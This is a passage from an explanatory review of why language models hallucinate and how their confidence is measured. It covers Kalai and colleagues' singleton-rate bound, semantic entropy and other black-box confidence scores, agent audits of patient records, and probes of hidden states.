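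Anything that prevents a model from telling valid texts from errors will therefore also cause it to generate errors. Sometimes the cause is the model's design. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, although there is only one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that this is partly due to how models divide words into tokens, and reports that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

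### Facts that appear once

A better design can't help with an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday, because the fact can't be inferred from the rest of the data. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

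An estimate due to Alan Turing uses the facts in the training data to measure how much the model has not seen. If one example is removed at random from the training data, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the argument by treating the birthdays missing from the training data as if they were drawn at random after training, since the data contain no information about them. Whatever rule the model uses to classify dates as valid or not, it will on average be wrong about half the time on these people. By the general theorem, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate, so it is at least about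 equal to the share of questions whose answers never appeared in the training data.

If 20% of birthday examples in the training data concern a birthday that appears only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. The third term can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18%. The figure of 20% is an approximation for very large training sets.

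The bound cannot be raised much, because the supplement describes a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. This model memorises every fact in the training data and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest.

This model can also abstain, but it outputs "I don't know" about an unseen birthday only as often as the training distribution does. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the bound did not cover questions or abstentions. The version that includes both shows that adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. A model that imitates such text learns how often people abstain, but it would need to abstain on the questions whose answers it lacks.

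The bound does not imply errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, and models do rarely get a country's capital wrong. But references to books and articles also usually appear several times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in bibliographies, and language models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles. The same explanation probably applies to Adam Kalai's dissertation, whose title three chatbots got wrong. The theorem about facts seen once therefore explains only some hallucinations.

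### How far the assumptions hold

The evidence for calibration is indirect because GPT-4's good results came from multiple-choice questions, whereas δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts. In principle, an auditor can estimate δ by comparing how often training texts and generated texts have probabilities above the threshold. This could work for birthdays, where there are exactly 364 wrong dates per person. For open-ended writing, nobody can count the possible errors, so the threshold is unknown.

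Miao and Kearns tested the earlier bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They considered treating it as an exact formula, but the coefficients varied considerably with model type, model size and data, so they studied only the general relationship between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, which reduced hallucination, as the theory predicts. Kalai and colleagues say this work largely corroborates the relationship. The results don't support calculating a precise error rate from the singleton rate.

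Real facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, or at least that none is much more likely than average. They acknowledge that someone who eats the same lunch every day violates this assumption, and that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of their bound, that a calibrated model must hallucinate and that its hallucination rate is close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. When facts are partly predictable, a calibrated model can still be bound to hallucinate, but at a rate much lower than that probability.

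Dividing texts into valid ones and errors is another simplification. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question about phones that a model answers for mobile phones when the user meant landlines. Nobody could classify that answer from the question and the reply alone. The division also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is invented throughout, since both count as errors. Other simplifications probably make the bound too low. The bound for arbitrary facts allows only one way of writing each fact, and the training data are assumed to contain no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors without these restrictions.

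Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, changes the predicted error rate most. The bound on once-seen facts applies to a model that has only its training data. A model that can consult a register of births can give a birthday it never saw in training. The general theorem still applies to the model and the register together, but it no longer predicts many errors because the combined system can tell right dates from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala argue that even a database built only from the training data can help, since a network may not store everything it has seen. But some birthdays are in no database, and when a search finds nothing, the model has to guess or abstain.

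### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim. They argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique from set theory:

1. List all the models, including every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on. List all possible questions in the same way.
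2. Define a "truth" whose answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on down the list.
3. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

A variation makes the true answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The logic is sound, but the proof defines the truth in step 2 only to contradict the models. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it fails, but not that chemistry or Scottish geography is such a world. A model could also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely, because any probability distribution over questions gives almost all of its weight to a finite number of them, and the model could answer those correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable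 but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states a reply of this kind in its title.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a simpler counterexample, a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood.

The two sides define hallucination differently. For Xu and colleagues, each question has exactly one correct output and any other output is a hallucination. If the correct output is "Edinburgh", then "I don't know" is a hallucination. Under that definition, they have shown that no model can answer every possible question, which few people would dispute. But hallucination usually means a plausible falsehood presented as fact, and the counterexample shows that a model can avoid that by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala likewise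 warn that their own bound does not make hallucination inevitable.

Still, the counterexample avoids errors by answering very few questions. In selective prediction terms, it has zero selective risk at very low coverage. A useful assistant has to answer a wide range of questions and abstain when it should, and the counterexample doesn't show how to build one.

### Why a careful assistant would be poorly calibrated

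Rearranging the theorem gives a lower limit on miscalibration:

δ ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − error rate.

If a model can't reliably recognise valid texts but still makes almost no errors, then δ, the measure of its miscalibration, must be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect an assistant that rarely makes errors to be poorly calibrated.

Suppose the model has learned 800 of the 1,000 birthdays, and post-training, which turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, teaches it to state those and to say "I don't know" about the other 200 people. It now makes no errors, but δ is 20% because it puts 20% of its probability on "I don't know", a sentence that never occurs in the training texts. The assistant is miscalibrated only in the sense that it abstains more often than the people who wrote those texts.

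The model's confidence in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated. If it gave 100% confidence to each of the 800 birthdays, the ECE of those answers would be zero. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* blurs the difference between this kind of calibration and the kind Kalai and Vempala formally define when it says that, in a calibrated model, a proportion q of the statements rated near q are factual. In their definition, the probability has to match how often a statement occurs in text. A model that reproduced true statements exactly as often as people write them would be calibrated by that definition, even though each statement would have a tiny probability and all of them would be true.

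GPT-4 became less calibrated on multiple-choice questions after post-training. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala presents this as an instance of what the theorem predicts, but the support is weak. The tests measured the probabilities of the options A to D, so a greater willingness to say "I don't know" can't explain the change, and Kalai and Vempala note that this is not the kind of calibration they study. The theorem doesn't imply that GPT-4 had to lose the calibration that users depend on when they rely on its confidence in its answers.

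Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucination, but in practice assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for abstaining. A later section examines their argument and experiment.

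## Reading confidence from a language model's answers

Three assistants each gave a different expansion of "PGGB", so at least two of them were wrong. The disagreement would have warned a user who compared all three replies, but not a user who saw only one. Researchers look for similar warnings from a single model by reading the probabilities it gives to its answers, asking it how sure it is, or asking it the same question several times and comparing the replies.

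Whoever runs a model can read its token probabilities with almost no extra computation, but many commercial services withhold them. Black-box methods need only the model's text, so a customer of any service can use them.

### Answer probabilities and self-evaluation

On a multiple-choice question, the confidence score comes from the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose a model gives next-token probabilities of 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.06 to D, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing A's probability by the sum for the four letters, 0.90, gives a confidence of 0.60 in A. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions, provided the questions were in the right format.

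Kadavath and colleagues then extended the idea to open questions. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt contains the question, the answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the confidence score, P(True). This avoids the problem of many wordings because the model chooses between two fixed options. It requires token probabilities and one more short pass through the model. They found that P(True) improved when the second prompt also listed other answers the model had generated for the same question.

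They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they know it, P(IK). Like the probes of internal activations in the next section, this requires labelled questions and access to the network. The estimates partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

### Confidence that the model states

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 black-box methods, including several ways of asking for this percentage. They used two small open models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of three open-ended datasets: TriviaQA (factual trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts)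 and CoQA (questions asked during a conversation). GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer was correct.

When a model reasons about a question, answers it and then states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage can be far too high. Qwen3-4B got 26% of the HotpotQA questions right and had an ECE of 64%. If the error was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 91%. GPT-5-mini did better on the same dataset, with 62% accuracy and an ECE of 12%.

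One way to get more reliable confidence is to ask the model to list several candidate answers and divide its confidence among them, with a share for "none of the above". It might give Paris 62%, London 18%, Berlin 5% and none of these 15%. This cut Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA from 64% to 20%, and raised the average AUROC across all models and open-ended datasets from 72% to 77%. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing candidates makes the model compare alternatives instead of judging one answer in isolation. The last option also lets the model express that the right answer may not be on the list, which the zip-code reader could not do.

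A model's stated confidence is less informative in words than in numbers. One method, which converts phrases such as "I am not very sure" into fixed numerical scores, had an average AUROC of 70%, the lowest of the four ways of asking for confidence. A model's hedging may reflect a writing style learned in training more than its chance of being right.

Asking five times and averaging the confidence of answers with the same meaning raised the AUROC by five to nine points for all four versions. Calibration usually improved too, but GPT-5-mini on CoQA was an exception. The model was right on about 95% of the questions, and averaging raised the ECE of its plain percentages from 1% to 11%, probably because a few stray answers pulled confidence below accuracy. The AUROC still rose from 68% to 73%.

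### Semantic entropy

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can serve as a confidence score, without the model having to state a percentage. A model that has learned a person's birthday will give the same date every time, while one that guesses among 365 dates will rarely repeat itself. Asking the same question several times should therefore expose many of the guesses that Kalai and colleagues' bound predicts.

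Counting identical replies would treat "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning first. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise implication, makes this judgement.
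3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning, for example as the group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −sum of p × ln p over the groups.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. An engineer with access to token probabilities can weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them.

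In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 70% for P(True) and 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because each question requires several full answers and comparisons between them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, although comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group reduces the number of comparisons.

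Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will produce ten matching answers in 35% of trials, so an entropy of zero doesn't mean that the model always gives the same answer.

The method misses a more important case, in which a model has learned a common misconception. The model may then give the same false answer ten times, and the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times. More samples won't help, because they only show what the model tends to produce. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, false answers that are arbitrary and change from one random draw to the next.

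Comparing a model's answer with another model's could catch some of the errors that the first model repeats. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work in which even a weaker second model added useful information to a model's agreement with itself. But two models trained on much the same text can give the same wrong answer.

### The black-box methods compared

The table shows eight of the methods Wang and Zhang tested. The AUROC and ECE for open questions are averages over four models and three datasets. The last column comes from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics that people often have false beliefs about.

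| Method | Answers needed | AUROC, open questions | ECE, open questions | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | One | 70% | 25% | 75% |
| Stated percentage | One | 72% | 23% | 76% |
| Confidence divided among candidates | One | 77% | 14% | 79% |
| Confidence divided among candidates, averaged | Five | 83% | 9% | 84% |
| Semantic entropy | Five | 76% | 16% | 69% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five | 78% | 15% | Not tested |
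| DiNCo | Several | 82% | 13% | Not tested |
| SteerConf | Several | 83% | 16% | 77% |

SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with each of the other samples and measures how well they support it. DiNCo starts from the model's stated confidence in each of several competing answers. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for "Edinburgh" and 0.6 for "Glasgow". Only one answer can be right, so the two confidences should total at most 1. They total 1.5, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by 1.5 to get 0.6 for "Edinburgh". It then averages this result with the agreement among repeated answers. SteerConf repeats the question with instructions that push the model towards more or less caution, and gives a high score if both the answer and the stated confidence stay consistent.

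Semantic entropy did no better here than one well-phrased request for confidence, but the test may have put it at a disadvantage. Without token probabilities, five answers can form only seven patterns of group sizes, from all five together to all five apart, so many questions receive the same score. Methods that use graded similarity between answers have fewer ties. The differences among them are small, however, and by a rough calculation, the AUROC for one model on one dataset has a standard error of about two points with 500 questions and 30% wrong answers.

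The choice of model matters more. With GPT-5-mini, asking once for confidence divided among candidate answers gave an AUROC of 80% to 83% on the three open-ended datasets, compared with 69% to 75% for semantic entropy. With Qwen3-30B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better, at 82% compared with 70%. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, but its cautious instructions lowered GPT-5-mini's confidence so much that its ECE on CoQA was 44%, even though it answered 96% of the questions correctly.

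Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better score. In one method, five agents with different roles propose answers and five others deliberate over them. Its average AUROC was 79%, only slightly above what one model achieved in one reply. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents in the minority may give way to a wrong majority.

Semantic entropy may have scored low on TruthfulQA because it misses errors that the model repeats across samples, although the change to multiple choice could also have contributed. The best method on this dataset, with an AUROC of 86%, has the model write an explanation in favour of each option before it assigns probabilities. But DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 66% with this method and about 80% with most others, possibly because the explanations for wrong options misled it.

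### Questions with several right answers

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer, but people also make requests that have many, such as to name an animal that lives in the desert. If a model answers "camel" five times, "scorpion" three times and "fennec fox" twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, the same as in the earlier example, even though every answer is correct.

Unclear questions cause the opposite problem. If someone asks when the war ended, a model sampled ten times may answer "1945" every time. The entropy is 0, even though the user may have meant a different war.

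In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested both problems with 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one from which they had removed so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. One of the questions with several right answers asked for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Human reviewers checked the questions. The test covered 16 methods and five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1.

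The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over the five models. This ratio measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects up to 75% of its answers, starting with the least confident. A value of 1 means the system rejects answers in the ideal order, and 0 means it does no better than rejecting them at random.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
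|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Sequence probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Semantic density combines token probabilities with graded similarity between the sampled answers. It was the best of the 16 methods on questions with one right answer, but lost much of its advantage in the other settings. Semantic entropy was the best on questions with several right answers, and was within 0.01 of the best in both mixed settings.

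Sequence probability was never more than 0.012 below semantic entropy, although it requires only one answer. Splitting probability among wordings, as in the capital of Scotland example, seems to do little harm on short factual questions, perhaps because a model tends to word its short answers the same way. An engineer with access to token probabilities could therefore start with sequence probability.

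How well stated confidence worked depended heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama-3.3-70B.

The other methods also do worse because a model that knows N equally good answers may give each a probability of 1/N. With eight desert animals, each gets 0.125, the same probability that a model that knew nothing would give each of eight guesses. Goloburda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the total probability of the valid answers stays fairly stable as their number grows. That total could help tell the two models apart, but computing it requires knowing which answers are valid. They also cite *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov and others, 2026), which found that methods can fall to nearly random performance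 when the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The results for unclear questions depend partly on the grading, which counted a request for clarification as right and any specific answer as wrong. The models almost never responded with such a request. A user would be less strict if the model happened to guess the intended meaning. Still, a single score isn't enough to choose the next step. If the model lacks a fact, it should look it up or abstain. If the question is unclear, it should request clarification, and if it has several good answers, it should give one.

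### Hallucinations that the scores miss

A wrong answer to a trivia question is only one kind of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. In the first, the model received a document, and its response counted as a hallucination if any part contradicted the document or went beyond it. The other tasks were short factual questions, long texts checked claim by claim against Wikipedia, and questions about things that do not exist, where the model should reject the premise.

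They found that the link between the scores and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The methods' rankings also changed considerably between tasks and models, although several poor methods stayed near the bottom. Some of the better methods ranked the responses similarly despite needing very different amounts of computation, so using the more computationally intensive one may bring little benefit.

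In the first task, such a mismatch can arise when an article doesn't mention the year a company was founded and a model adds the correct year to its summary. The added year is a hallucination by this definition. But the model may assign it a high probability and produce it every time, so neither token probabilities nor repeated samples would reveal the hallucination, while checking the summary against the article would.

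Longer answers have more room for errors and also lower sequence probabilities, so a confidence score might appear to detect hallucinations when it only measures length. Agnimo and colleagues included the number of tokens as a baseline for this reason.

This study was limited to Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, all small models from 2023, because its first task relied on responses that people had already labelled. Stated confidence improved with stronger models in the other two comparisons, so the strength of the link may differ for current models. But the problem with the founding year doesn't depend on a model being weak.

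### Does confidence survive rewording?

A score should stay the same when only the wording changes and move when the meaning does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned this into three measures:

- Robustness is high if rewording the prompt leaves the confidence in an equivalent answer unchanged.
- Stability is high if answers with the same meaning, such as "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh", get the same confidence.
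- Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings, such as "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow", get different confidence.

They tested ten methods on 11 models with up to 123 billion parameters, using questions from four datasets. The methods included sequence probability, P(True), stated confidence and several trained estimators. They left out agreement among samples because their own measures also compare several responses.

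Most of the methods were robust and stable, so rewording largely left their confidence scores unchanged. But their sensitivity was very low, and they often gave similar scores to answers that contradicted each other.

Low sensitivity also makes the good results less reassuring, because a score that is always 0.9 is perfectly robust and stable. In Ortiz's video test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's median stated confidence behaved this way.

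Ordinary metrics can hide the problem. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions, spread evenly in difficulty from trivial to impossible, with ten answers to each. One simulated score equalled the chance of answering the question correctly, whichever answer was given. Its ECE was about zero and its AUROC was 83%, as high as that of the best methods in Wang and Zhang's test, but its sensitivity was zero.

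Such a score is still useful for deciding which questions to refer to a person, because hard questions produce more errors, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. P(IK) has this limitation by design, since it depends only on the question. Semantic entropy does too, because it gives one value for the spread of the whole set of answers. If five of ten answers name one city, three name another and two name a third, all ten get the same score of 1.03 nats.

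The studies don't agree on a best method. Semantic entropy and similar measures of agreement rank answers moderately well across many models, and their rankings worsen less than those from stated confidence when questions have several right answers. Stated confidence can match or beat these measures for stronger models on questions with one right answer, especially when the prompt asks for alternatives. Combining the two worked best in Wang and Zhang's test, but that test did not include questions written to be unclear or to have several right answers.

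### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Confidence can be high for each step but low for the task as a whole, as with the claims in a biography.

An early mistake can also carry through to the result. Suppose an agent is checking whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. It looks up the patient's normal level of creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail, and compares later measurements with it. If it picks the wrong value for the normal level, it may do everything else correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion with high confidence. Wang and Zhang list other sources of uncertainty that a score for a single answer doesn't account for, including changes of plan, feedback from tools and accumulated mistakes.

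A score for the final result also comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or changed a record. The agent would need to signal doubt before any step that can't be undone.

Repeated sampling is also harder to use, because running a long task five times takes about five times the compute, and two runs can reach the same result by different valid routes. In Wang and Zhang's test, a method that measures agreement between steps of reasoning had an AUROC of only 70% on open questions and 50% on multiple choice, which is no better than chance. They attribute the weak result on open questions to sound chains of reasoning that differ in their details.

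*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' stated confidence with their success rate. Sixteen agent systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audited 750 cases from patient records. For each case, a system had to search the record, apply the relevant clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or indeterminate for one of two reasons. It then stated its confidence as a percentage. An audit counted as a success if the verdict matched the reference.

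On the 375 cases set aside for choosing thresholds, the systems' accuracy ranged from 66% to 76% and their AUROC from 56% to 71%. Even in the half of cases where a system was most confident, 16% to 26% of its verdicts were wrong. The more accurate systems were no better at assigning lower confidence to their wrong verdicts (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12).

This difference affects how much people have to review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but AUROCs of 60% and 68%. Chatrath and colleagues calculated what share of each model's audits a clinician would have to review for the model and clinician together to be right at least 76% of the time, assuming the clinician is right in 90% of reviewed cases. As a safety margin, they set each model's threshold for review to reach 81% on the first half of the cases. On the other half,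 the clinician would have to review 39% of GPT-5.4's audits and 30% of Sonnet 5's.

By a rough calculation from the same figures, random audits would have had to cover about 48% of cases for either system to reach 81%. Using stated confidence to choose the audits therefore saved some work for GPT-5.4 and considerably more for Sonnet 5. But the target still allowed almost one verdict in four to be wrong, and nobody measured whether clinicians would be right 90% of the time on cases where the agents report low confidence.

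An agent that states only a few distinct confidence levels can also limit the choice of threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five percentages across all its audits. No threshold between them met the target on the first half of the cases, so the only policy left was to send every audit to a clinician.

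## Evidence from inside language models

Almost all the scores in the previous section are computed from a model's output: its words, its token probabilities, or the agreement among several replies. The model's internal computation might contain a better sign that an answer is wrong, and a researcher who can run the model on her own computers can look for it.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds an update to it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. A researcher can build one in four steps:

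1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers, and record the hidden state at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question.
2. Label each question 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if it did not.
3. Fit the weights w and the constant b in

   P(answer is correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))],

   where w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state h by its weight and adds up the results.
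4. Test the probe on questions left out of steps 1 to 3.

Probing does not change the model. A probe that reads the end of the question makes its prediction before the model writes anything, so an engineer could block a likely error before a user sees it.

### Probes compared with output scores

Token probabilities can't contain any information that the final hidden state lacks, because the model computes them from it. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about correctness is lost on the way to the output. They trained probes on four sets of information, each including the one before. The smallest set described the meanings of 20 sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, PopQA (short questions about people and things of varying fame) and MMLU (multiple-choice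 exam questions).

| Information given to the probe | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 | PopQA, Qwen2.5 | PopQA, Llama 3.1 | MMLU, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 87.1% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 79.6% |
| Plus token probabilities | 88.4% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 80.3% |
| Plus hidden states | 90.8% | 89.9% | 96.5% | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Plus the separate updates within each layer | 91.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 80.7% |

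Using the model's hidden states helped, but usually by only one or two points. Established scores that need no labelled answers, such as semantic entropy, did no better than the probe trained on the same kind of information. When a probe beats such a score, part of its advantage may therefore come from the labelled answers rather than from access to the hidden states.

The average gain from using hidden states was small, but they helped most with errors that the model made confidently, which are the errors that a confidence threshold lets through. Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of the hidden state that have little influence on the token probabilities. Those parts predicted correctness on their own, but added almost nothing when combined with the rest of the hidden state. This is evidence against the hidden state containing much additional information about correctness that never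 reaches the output.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) studied how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. They described this path with eleven measures, such as how sharply it turns and how early it points towards its final direction, and gave a probe these measures and the probability of the chosen answer. They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set, the probe ranked answers better than the answer probability alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage fell from 7.3% to 5.3% on MMLU, and from 25.6% to 8.8% on questions about summaries of documents.

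Each probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions of the kind it was tested on, while the answer probability used none. When Eusebi and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, the probes beat the answer probability in only some cases. The warning signs also differed between tasks. A probe on the raw hidden states of all layers did much better on the summaries than the path measures did (for Llama-3.1-8B, an average risk of 13.0% compared with 21.1%), so the main benefit of the path measures is that people can interpret them.

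Probes can transfer better than this. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on TriviaQA questions and applied it to other datasets. A classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text did slightly better on TriviaQA, but the probe did better on every other dataset except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

### Does a probe read knowledge or difficulty?

A probe could do well by detecting only how difficult each question is, without detecting anything about what the model knows. The score that Xia and colleagues simulated tracked only difficulty and still had a high AUROC. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could read a problem's difficulty from a model's hidden states, and that uncertainty about the next token did not explain the result.

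*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's errors can be predicted from another model's hidden states, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. If Gemma's hidden states predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own do, the probe doesn't depend on anything particular to Llama. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage.

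But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states might detect that Gemma lacks a fact, and be right about Llama only because Llama usually lacks it too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states now beat the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe's score and a perfect one. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, as expected if it came from recalling facts. On maths questions, the model's own hidden states gave no advantage.

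So only a little of the signal is private to the model. Calculated from the published differences, the AUROC of the models' own probes on these factual questions averaged only about 50% to 58% across layers, which is close to guessing. The result also weakens the conclusion of *No Answer Needed* that hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence. Its probe may have transferred well because hidden states represent difficulty better than a summary of the text does.

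Comparing several attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Before the model had stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 74%, while token probabilities and features of the question did little better than chance. The test used only 73 pairs of attempts, and the 95% interval was 64% to 83%. In 78% of a second set of 237 pairs, the answer appeared later in the correct attempt than in the wrong one, so the probe may have detected how close the model was to finishing rather than whether it was right.

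### Confidence at a fixed difficulty

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty by making their own questions. They showed pictures to Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 and asked questions with two possible answers, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. Many pictures had the same difference in contrast but different random noise. They measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two answers, which comes from the model's output and not its hidden states.

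In all four models, the gap separated right answers from wrong ones even among equally hard pictures, so it reflected more than difficulty. As the pictures got easier, the gap also widened for correct answers and, with one exception, shrank for wrong ones. A gap that reflected only difficulty would have widened for both. The shrinking gap makes sense if the model weighs noisy evidence, because when noise overturns strong evidence, it usually does so only narrowly.

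The same pattern appeared when Qwen compared the populations of two cities from memory, although it was right only 61.8% of the time. With blurred pictures of more complicated scenes, the gap still predicted whether an answer was correct, even after accounting for the amount of blur, but it no longer shrank for wrong answers as the pictures got clearer.

Kumaran and colleagues then let a model withdraw its answers about contrast, and told it to abstain unless an answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. It kept 12.3% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were right, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. The logit gap predicted which answers it withdrew better than the difficulty of the picture did (AUROC 84% versus 80%). Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal. That is fair as a description of how well the model ranked its answers, but its threshold was far too high.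 The 87.7% of answers it withdrew were right 91.2% of the time, well above the 60% it had been told to require.

### The familiar-name circuit

The logit gap and abstention were correlated in that experiment, and a successful probe also shows only a correlation. Researchers can get stronger evidence from an intervention, in which they change the activity inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

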